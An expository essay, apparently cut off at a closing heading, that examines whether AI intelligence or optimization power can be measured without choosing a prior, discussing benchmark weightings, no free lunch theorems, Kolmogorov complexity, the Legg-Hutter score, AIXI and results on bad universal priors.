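# Can an AI System's Optimization Power Be Measured Without a Prior?

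## What is measured, and where a prior enters

An AI system's optimization power is the extent to which it steers events toward results that rank high on some ordering of preferences. A system does well at some tasks and badly at others, so anyone who wants a single figure for its optimization power, or for the closely related notion of general intelligence, has to decide how much each task counts. These weights are also called a prior, a term from Bayesian statistics for the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. The question is whether anyone can measure a system's power without choosing such weights.

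In practice, people already compare AI systems as if ability were one quantity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that decision-makers, scientists and the public urgently need a definition that lets them rank AI systems against each other and against humans. Meanwhile, companies publish their own rankings. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, named Claude Opus 4.8 "the most intelligent available model" for scoring 56 on its index, against 55 for GPT-5.5. The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which combines nine tests in four categories. Each category counts for 25% of the score, and each test for between 5% and 15%. A set of 91 office tasks counts for 15%, and a set of 657 workflow-automation tasks counts for 5%. Someone chose these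 weights, and the choice affects the overall scores. If one model leads by 20 points on one test and trails by 20 on another, moving five percentage points of weight from the first test to the second shifts the overall gap by two points, twice the June margin.

The research organisation Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into a single "general capability" scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which fits a statistical model that places the ability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The result still depends on which benchmarks are included.

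Such numbers have also begun to appear near safety decisions. Several AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, reports that Anthropic used a version of the method when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. This account is second-hand, and it describes tracking progress over time, not deciding when a safeguard is required.

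### Agents, environments and scores

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then makes the terms exact. An agent, or policy, is a rule that chooses each action based on everything seen so far. An environment is a process that returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Both may involve chance.

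Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, always guessing "one" wins half the rounds and always guessing "two" wins a quarter. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "one" wins 18% of the rounds and "two" wins 81%. Which policy is better overall depends on how much weight each pair of coins gets. "One" is better only if the fair coins get more than about 72% of the weight.

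Even within one environment, someone has to define what doing well means. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every round with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 forever. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on, so which agent does better depends on how one values early reward against late. To avoid a free parameter for this preference, Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. This removes the parameter, but, as they acknowledge, the preference about time is then built into the rewards.

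Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and w(μ) for the weight of that environment. An overall score then has the form

Score(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use the same form for language models. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. They note that two models with the same average may fail on quite different tasks, one on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest, so they propose looking at how success falls off as tasks get harder. They claim that the resulting quantity stays stable when the mix of tasks changes. This seems too strong, because the success rate at each level of difficulty is still an average over tasks drawn from Q, and someone must first place the tasks on a scale of difficulty.

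### Three places for a choice

A prior enters most visibly in the weights over environments. One could at least try weighting finitely many environments equally, but equal weights over infinitely many cannot sum to one. Legg and Hutter conclude that some environments must count for more than others, and the Legg-Hutter score takes its weights from universal computation.

A prior can also enter through the goal, or preference ordering. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal is part of the environment because the environment provides the rewards. A maze with a reward at the north exit and the same maze with the reward at the south exit are different environments, so weights over environments are also weights over goals. Other measures look at the outcome a system achieves and need the goal as a separate input. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure in bits relative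 to a goal and a baseline, and gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking sequence. The result is an achievement with odds of about one in a billion if a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and no achievement if nobody did.

Those odds depend on a baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the system did not act. Even when everyone agrees on the goal, there can still be a choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) lists the baseline as a separate input from the preferences, and allows it to mean either what happens if one does nothing or what happens if one takes some default action. These can differ. One reader of the post objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that finding the correct default is more or less the whole problem.

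### Three meanings of "prior-free"

A measure is prior-free if its result does not depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. People can mean at least three things by this, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

Taken literally, "without a prior" means that the measure uses no weights at all. For instance, one agent could count as better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in some. This rule can't rank the two coin-guessers above, since each does better than the other in some environment.

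Someone might instead allow weights but claim that the ranking is the same under all reasonable ones. This claim depends mostly on which weights count as reasonable. If every set of weights does, the claim reduces to the literal one, because a critic can always put all the weight on a single environment where the favoured agent loses. If only some do (say, those that give fair coins at least 80%), the ranking of the coin-guessers is the same under all of them, but the choice of 80% then has to be justified.

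Another option is to openly use a particular set of weights and argue that something other than taste could determine them, such as how often tasks occur in the world or the mathematics of computation. To refute this argument, a critic has to produce different weights that are equally well justified.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show that when every possible objective function gets equal weight, all search algorithms that never revisit a point perform equally well on average. Equal weights therefore cannot rank these algorithms by average performance, though they look like the neutral choice wherever they are possible.

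Each of three boxes either holds a prize or does not, so there are 8 possible layouts. The layout 110 has prizes in boxes 1 and 2 only. A searcher may open two boxes.

| Layout | Prizes from boxes 1 and 2 | Prizes from boxes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

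Choosing the second box based on what the first contained does not help. Four layouts remain after the first box is opened, and each unopened box holds a prize in exactly two of them, so every searcher finds 1.0 prizes on average.

If instead only the layouts 110 and 011 count, with equal weight, opening boxes 1 and 2 yields 2 prizes in the first layout and 1 in the second, an average of 1.5. Opening boxes 1 and 3 yields an average of 1.0. Changing only the weights has made it possible for one searcher to be more skilled than another.

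Igel and Toussaint state the general theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It covers a finite set of places to search, a finite set of values, and every possible assignment of values to places. It compares any two searchers that never look in the same place twice and learn only the values they uncover. For any number of steps and any way of scoring the values found, both searchers reach each possible score on the same number of assignments. (In the table, both columns contain two 0s, four 1s and two 2s.) These equal counts mean equal performance only if every assignment has the same weight, which is the theorem's condition.

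The condition can be loosened a little. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened version, which covers a smaller set of equally weighted assignments exactly when the set contains every rearrangement of each of its members. The pair 110 and 011 fails because 101 is missing. With 101 added, every searcher expects 4/3 prizes. Their own extension to unequal weights requires only that rearrangements of one another have the same weight, so a searcher may be sure that two of the three boxes are full and still have no reason to prefer one box over another. Sets that meet the sharpened condition are rare: by their formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of layouts qualify in the three-box case, and the share shrinks extremely fast as problems grow. The theorems also mostly fail for functions on the real numbers, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).

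David Wolpert, who proved the original no free lunch theorems for search with William Macready, largely accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats uniform weights as a tool for proofs, and he never recommended them as a belief. He concludes from the mathematics that an algorithm's performance is an inner product of two lists, which is the weighted sum from above. One list describes how the algorithm behaves on each problem, and the other gives the probability of each problem. An algorithm does well to the degree that the two lists align. Knowing only that real problems are not uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because an algorithm that beats another under some distributions does correspondingly worse under the rest.

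Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, which chooses among methods by testing them on data held back from training. Under uniform weights, choosing the method with the *worst* result works just as well on unseen cases as choosing the one with the best. No scientist would choose the worst, so Wolpert infers that scientists share a prior that nobody has managed to write down, and that the same prior justifies contests with hidden test data.

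### Programs as a source of weights

One proposal for such a prior is to favour simple problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning where the data are simple. Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments based on Kolmogorov complexity assume a particular prior and then derive the advantage of simplicity from it. He is right that the prior is an assumption, but deciding whether it is an arbitrary one requires a definition of "simple".

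The definition starts from the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by a finite list of rules. Since each list is finite, one can number all the machines: T₁, T₂, and so on. A universal machine U accepts the number i together with an input x and computes whatever Tᵢ would compute from x. As Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, notes, infinitely many machines can do this. Picking one as the reference machine fixes the meaning of program length, and the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it there:

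K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them digit by digit takes about 40 billion bits, whereas a program that sums a known series for π fits in a line or two. Most strings cannot be shortened much because there are too few short programs. Fewer than a quarter of all n-bit strings have a program shorter than n − 2 bits. A layout of n boxes is an n-bit string, so uniform weights over layouts put more than three quarters of the total on layouts with almost no pattern for a searcher to exploit.

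Favouring simplicity means giving more weight to whatever has a shorter program. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. Over all possible programs these weights would add up to infinity, so only self-delimiting programs are allowed, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The weights of any such set sum to at most 1, by a theorem of Kraft. Weighting all computable environments this way gives a universal prior, in which every environment gets some weight and those with shorter programs get more.

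Program length depends on the machine, as anyone who has written the same routine in two programming languages knows. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let T be any other machine, and let q be its shortest program for x. T has some number i in the list, so U can produce x from a program made of two parts, a prefix that encodes i and then q itself. The prefix depends on T and has the same length whatever x is. Hence there is a constant b_T such that

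K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b_T for every x.

The argument requires a U that accepts q unchanged, with at most a fixed number of extra bits. Bédard calls such machines additively optimal, and not every universal machine is one. A machine that requires q to be written as a string of q ones can still simulate every other machine, but its programs become far longer. If U and V are both additively optimal, the inequality holds in both directions, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a constant b_UV, which depends on the two machines but not on x. Likewise, the shortest LISP and Python programs for a string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every string.

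## The Legg-Hutter score, which takes its weights from universal computation

The Legg-Hutter score combines an agent's results in infinitely many environments into one number, using program length to set the weights. It is the most developed attempt to take the weights from mathematics rather than from a test designer's taste. Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, most of which describe an individual who deals with surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Legg and Hutter summarized these definitions as "achieving goals in a wide range of environments."

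### Building the score

To make this exact, Legg and Hutter first limit the range to environments whose probabilities for observations and rewards a program can compute. They don't allow every possible rule for assigning these probabilities because there are uncountably many, and most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. Most would also offer an agent very little structure to learn. The environments can still involve chance. No program can reliably predict a series of fair coin flips, but a very short one can state that heads has probability one half on each flip. Legg and Hutter also note that standard physics contains no law that is incomputable in this sense, so the range plausibly includes the world that real agents live in.

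Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering the agent's position. An agent has seen only some past observations, which many environments could have produced, so to act it has to treat some of these environments as more likely than others. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will normally answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer. Legg and Hutter infer that intelligence includes using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

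The razor can fail in a particular case. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note. An intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A player too dull to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should reward good use of the razor on average rather than in every case, so simple environments must count for more.

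The universal prior gives them this advantage. Each environment μ gets the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the score of agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Every score lies between 0 and 1. Adding the results up at all assumes that performance in one environment is comparable with performance in another, as *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out.

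The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment that takes a long program to specify gets little weight, even if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess and chess is a fairly complex environment. A simple learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which action has given the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats that action, which is enough to exploit basic regularities in many environments. It fails where the reward comes only from switching between "up" and "down", because it does not remember its last action. An agent with a longer memory solves this. In another environment, modeled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn. Climbing gives no reward,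 but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs.

This ordering matches intuition, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and do not calculate the scores. An agent with a larger table needs more experience to fill it, so the simpler learner could well earn more reward where the last action is irrelevant.

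### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula also determines a best possible agent. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, rewrite the sum as performance in a single environment:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^−K(μ) · μ.

Here ξ is a mixture of all the environments, in which each one's weight acts as its probability. An agent's weighted average reward across the separate environments equals its expected reward in ξ, so the highest score goes to AIXI, the agent that plans perfectly for ξ.

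AIXI starts with the weights 2^−K(μ) as its beliefs. After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the observation. Suppose only two environments remain, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the odds are four to one in favour of the shorter. If the next observation had probability 1/8 in the shorter environment and was certain in the longer one, the odds become two to one in favour of the longer. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the new weights, taking into account everything it might later see and do.

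*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because its calculation already includes the later rewards that an action can bring by reducing uncertainty. The paper also explains that AIXI is "best" in the sense that no other agent has a higher average under these weights, though some can beat it in particular environments.

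No program can compute AIXI or the score. The score depends on K(μ) for infinitely many environments μ. To find K(μ), one would have to run every program shorter than the shortest one known to produce μ and check whether any of them also produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all, so one can't always rule out a shorter program that produces μ.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives another argument, originally from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The predictor inside AIXI eventually learns to predict every computable sequence of bits. If an ordinary program could do the same, we could run it and, at each step, choose a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence would be computable because the program is, but the program would never learn to predict it. So no program can learn to predict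 every computable sequence.

Legg and Hutter think a definition can be useful even if nobody can compute it, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, a sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random despite having a hidden pattern. Defining intelligence by a fixed list of benchmarks has the same weakness. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a large sample of environments, with a computable substitute for K that also counts running time. Researchers later built a practical test along these lines.

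### The choice of machine

The designer of an IQ test has to decide how much verbal puzzles count compared with visual ones, and that decision reflects a culture and a theory of the mind. Legg and Hutter hope to avoid this by taking their weights from computation. All the general models of computation proposed so far have turned out to be equally powerful, which suggests that computation is a basic mathematical notion rather than a product of culture. Legg and Hutter call their measure objective and write that it does not depend on any subjective criteria.

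K depends on the reference machine. Suppose two agents, A and B, earn the same reward in every environment except three. The other environments add the same amount to both scores, so we can leave them out of the comparison.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward of B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Complexity on the first machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 8 bits |
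| Weight on the first machine | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/256 |
| Complexity on the second machine | 6 bits | 3 bits | 8 bits |
| Weight on the second machine | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1/256 |

On the first machine, A gets 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.119, and B gets about 0.094. On the second machine, A gets about 0.039 and B about 0.124, so the order reverses although neither agent has changed. Even a small difference between machines can matter. If environment 1 took 4 bits on the first machine instead of 3, A and B would tie exactly.

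The invariance theorem only loosely limits how much the choice of machine can change the scores. If complexities on two machines differ by at most b bits, each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^b, and so does each score. One agent's score could fall by that factor while the other's rises by it, so an agent is guaranteed to keep its lead only if its score is more than 2^(2b) times the other's. In the example, b is 3, so A's score would have to be more than 64 times B's, but it is only about 1.27 times B's. If b were 100 bits, the required factor would be about 10^60.

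Sterkenburg explains why the theorem can seem stronger than it is. For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as sequences get longer, but for a fixed sequence, one can choose machines that make the complexities differ by any amount. The Legg-Hutter score depends mostly on environments with short programs, where a difference of a few bits matters most.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2006, when they wrote that they "simply pick one universal Turing machine" and fix it. They warned that changing the machine could be significant for agents less complex than the machine itself. In their 2007 paper, they call the measure objective but also admit that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They propose limiting the machine's complexity, for example by limiting the number of its internal states and tape symbols, to make it harder to build a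 favourite environment into the machine.

Legg and Hutter expect a switch between two simple machines to affect highly intelligent agents only slightly, since such agents can deal with many kinds of environment. For simple learners, they say the order was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine", which is more reassuring than their warning a year earlier. They give no calculations for either claim. A limit on complexity would still leave many machines to choose from, and they acknowledge that nobody had found an elegant way to single one out.

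### Is simplicity the right basis?

The best defence of the weights is that any agent with general ability must favour some environments over others, and that simplicity is the most general basis for doing so. The no free lunch theorems support the first claim. When a critic cited them as proof that universal intelligence is impossible, Legg and Hutter replied that the score does not use uniform weights. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that, for classification problems, a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity allows some learners to outperform others. It argues that this prior favours structure in general rather than any particular class of structured problems.

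Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of someone who has seen only black ravens and does not think the next one is equally likely to be black, white or red. Every animal or machine that learns has to exploit some structure in the world, and general intelligence would be futile if there were none. They acknowledge David Hume's objection that trusting assumptions about this structure because they have worked so far is itself an inductive argument, and therefore circular.

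Experiments also suggest that one preference for simplicity works in quite unrelated fields. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* describes tests in which researchers reshaped tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers also found that language models favour sequences with short descriptions, even before any training.

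A further, weaker reason to favor simplicity is that any choice of weights must do so to some degree in the long run. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and the total weight is finite, so the combined share of environments with programs longer than n bits must shrink toward zero as n grows. This constraint doesn't determine how to order the first million environments, which may decide the ranking.

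The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to judge performance over a wide range of environments but reject Occam's razor as its basis. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. Machine-learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as better predictions outside the training data, but these reasons do not require the world to be simple. They add that simple and complex things coexist in nature, from elementary particles to galaxies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats the objection and calls the razor's relevance to decisions unclear.

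Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory instead. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Several actions usually remain, and Dominitz and Manski think no method of choosing among them is best.

The charge of vagueness does not apply to the score, because K is exact once the machine is fixed. The galaxies are not strong evidence, since a short program can produce very intricate results. But the lack of a foundation is a real problem, because Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that use Occam's razor would do well on average. Their high scores therefore cannot show that the razor works well in the real world.

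The experiments give independent support only for a general preference for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) suggests that some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and classify data rather than from the world itself. Almost any prior can also count as a preference for simplicity because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, one can design a code that gives the prior's most probable objects the shortest descriptions. The two machines in the example both favour simple environments, but different environments are simple on each machine. So even if generality requires some simplicity bias, that requirement does not determine which machine to use.

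Sterkenburg also questions what simplicity contributes. Universal predictors are reliable because they give every computable pattern some weight, whatever machine defines them, and the proof does not need Occam's razor. For agents that act as well as predicting, reliability can depend on the prior. In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports later work showing that a bad universal prior can prevent this.

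### How Legg and Hutter use the score in 2026

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and thirteen colleagues, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the point where a system roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher and would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the theoretical end point of the continuum.

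They say that their use of the score "is not literal", and they define both AGI and ASI by comparison with people. A literal use would be hard because nobody knows what a human would score. In 2007 Legg and Hutter speculated that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a method for training a language model, not with a trained model. On a limited set of benchmarks, a specialized algorithm may do better than AIXI.

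They still describe the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" and say that it follows from first principles. But they also discuss the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be relevant to ours. Restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest would require strong assumptions, and a strict cut-off would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder option is to change the universal machine. Theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant because of the invariance theorem, but Genewein and colleagues concede that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then largely determine the weights, and someone would have to decide which sources are interesting.

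The concession does little to weaken the idea of a continuum. An ASI in their sense beats people at virtually every task people care about, so it should rank above a human under any weights spread widely over such tasks. As with A and B, the score can rank two systems with different strengths only after someone has chosen a machine.

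## The argument that every such score is relative to the weights

Agents A and B changed places because the second machine had a shorter program for environment 2, where B does well. Someone who wanted B to win could choose the machine for that reason. Several researchers have shown that a suitable machine can put nearly any agent close to the top of the ranking, or AIXI close to the bottom.

### One environment can decide the score

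Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment there is a universal machine on which that environment almost alone determines every agent's score. His proof starts from an ordinary universal machine and builds a second one with three kinds of program:

- The one-bit program 1 computes the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between one and nine 0s, followed by a 1, never halts.
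- A program that consists of ten 0s followed by p does whatever the ordinary machine does with p.

The new machine is universal, since it can run every old program with ten extra bits. Those bits divide each old program's weight by 1,024. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2, and all the others together get at most 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the chosen environment therefore scores between 0.400 and 0.401, however well or badly it does in the others. Using more than ten 0s reduces the weight of the other environments even further.

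Hibbard points out that a milder concentration occurs on every machine, because the weights have a finite sum. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of up to about 100 bits determine almost the whole score. But the boundary depends on the machine. With a thousand 0s in Hibbard's construction, only one environment has a complexity below 1,000 bits.

Hibbard also doubts that shorter programs should get more weight. Occam's razor favours short programs when a predictor is looking for one that matches its data. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, the programs are the environments in which the agent is tested. Longer ones tend to be harder, so one could argue that they deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that this is impossible with infinitely many environments, so he tries a finite version of the measure.

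In the finite version, each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states, and all machines with the same number of states get equal weight. Program length plays no role, so nobody can manipulate it. Hibbard adds the condition that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and then proves that all agents get the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that are identical except for one reward. For example, pressing a certain button in state 7 might give a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent can be in state 7 only once, and up to that point it has seen the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Every success in one environment thus has a matching failure in the other. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition, because the second law of thermodynamics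 prevents the universe from repeating a state.

Weights based on program length can favour a single environment, and equal weights can't distinguish between any agents. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, using numbers for actions and observations and setting a minimum and maximum program length. Similar actions would then usually have similar results, as in the physical world, and the length limits would stop one environment from dominating. But someone still has to choose the language, and Hibbard justifies the choice by its resemblance to our world, which is a fact about physics rather than computation.

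### AIXI under a hostile prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter argued that AIXI has the same weakness. Hutter, who invented AIXI, had called it "completely and essentially uniquely defined" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

Their basic tool is a short lemma about mixing. A prior counts as universal if it gives every environment in the class some positive weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights of a universal prior by 0.01 and gives the remaining 0.99 to one computable environment. Every weight is still positive, so the new prior is universal too. In symbols, if ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any environment in the class, then

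ξ′ = q·ξ + q′·ρ

is also a universal mixture, provided that q is greater than 0 and q + q′ is at most 1. The word "universal" sounds as if it guarantees some balance between environments, but it only excludes weights of zero.

Consider an agent with two buttons, left and right. Suppose that the AIXI for the original prior presses left first. Let ρ be the environment in which pressing left first leads to no reward ever, and pressing right first leads to the maximum total reward of 1. With a weight of 0.99 on ρ and 0.01 on the original mixture, the scores are

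AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × V(AIXI, ξ) ≤ 0.01

Any agent π that presses right first: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × V(π, ξ) ≥ 0.99.

An agent that always presses right and ignores its observations scores at least 0.98 higher than AIXI. Two agents that differ only in their first press can score at opposite ends of the scale. The environment ρ is also not hard to construct. No program can compute AIXI's behaviour in general, but ρ depends only on AIXI's first press. There are two possible first presses, each gives a short program for ρ, and one of those programs must be correct.

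Two details weaken the example slightly. First, an agent that tosses a coin for its first press scores about 0.5, so the claim about a gap in the middle of the scale holds only for agents that do not randomize. Leike and Hutter's paper covered only such agents, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that reworks the proofs, limits the claim to them. Second, the exact numbers depend on what counts as a universal prior. Legg and Hutter's formula uses only the shortest program for each environment, so no environment can get more than half the weight. Under that formula, a machine like Hibbard's would give AIXI a score near 0 and its rivals at least 0.5, which still reverses the order.

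An AIXI that used the new prior for its own decisions would press right and return to the top. So far, the example shows only what happens when the agent and the score use different priors. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* damages the agent's own decisions.

For any computable policy π, such as "always press left," we can define an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. We then give this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the new environment starts out 100 times as probable as ξ. As long as AIXI follows π, both make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change these odds. AIXI therefore expects at most 1/101 of the maximum reward from any departure, even if ξ alone predicts the full reward for it. It will stick to π whenever it expects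 more than 0.01 of the maximum reward from doing so.

The policy can be very poor. Leike and Hutter describe a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, where AIXI would keep following a policy that gets one bit in three right, even though guessing by coin toss gets one in two. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, ran one with a dogmatic prior in a small grid world with a reward dispenser on one tile. The agent stayed in its corner and never overcame its prior.

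The dogmatic prior leads to two results about scores. The first starts with a policy π that has nearly the lowest possible score under the original prior. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π imitates π, so it also gets nearly the lowest score, even though its formula is unchanged and its prior is still universal.

The second result is that any computable policy π can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter note that this includes doing nothing. The proof uses the dogmatic prior for π, under which AIXI imitates π. AIXI always has the highest score when the score uses its own prior, so π must score almost as high.

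This prior takes the reward away from agents that do anything, rather than making it rewarding to do nothing, so the maximum itself may be low. To give "do nothing" a score near 1, one can use the mixing lemma directly and put 0.99 of the weight on an environment that gives the full reward to agents that never act.

Leike and Hutter also constructed a universal prior, the *indifference prior*, under which all agents tie if only the first m steps matter. The machine that defines the prior reads the first m bits of every program as instructions to swap or not to swap the agent's buttons at each step, then runs the rest of the program. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so no sequence of presses does better than any other. The tie resembles the one in Hibbard's finite result, but it occurs under a universal prior, which was supposed to avoid it.

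### Why prediction is better protected than action

Theorists had a good reason to think that the choice of machine was harmless. AIXI's predictor makes only a limited number of errors on any computable bit sequence x, at most some multiple of K(x). By the invariance theorem, even a badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of errors over an infinite sequence. Theorists therefore prove only results that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the choice matters little once everyone agrees on some minimal machine as a common reference.

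A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it receives the next bit no matter what it predicted. Suppose the prior favours a false hypothesis over the true one by a million to one. The true hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty, and the false one gives each bit a probability of one half. Every new bit halves the odds in favour of the false hypothesis, and after 20 bits they are about even. After 30 bits, the true hypothesis is ahead by about a thousand to one.

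Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth. But AIXI gets no evidence about actions it does not take. The threatening environment differs from the original mixture only after AIXI departs from π, and the threat keeps it from ever departing. Its false belief can therefore last forever without causing a wrong prediction. In prediction tasks, the problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then has no effect.

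One possible repair for AIXI is to make it explore more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* analyses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The thesis proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result eventually shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, whatever the prior. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because some environments contain traps, and an agent that explores enough to satisfy the guarantee will have to enter them. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so its shortfall counts as zero.

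Making the agent explore also doesn't solve the problem with the score, because the weights in the score stay the same. In the two-button case, an agent that explores a lot but happens to press left first still scores at most 0.01.

Even for prediction, the invariance theorem limits only the errors of universal predictors, which can learn any computable pattern. It does not fix the ranking of simpler predictors. For example, if one predictor always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, which has the better average score depends on whether the weights favour sequences with more 0s or more 1s. Rankings of ordinary predictors are therefore as relative to the weights as rankings of agents are. Prediction differs from action in how well a learner can overcome its own prior.

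### Are these machines too contrived to matter?

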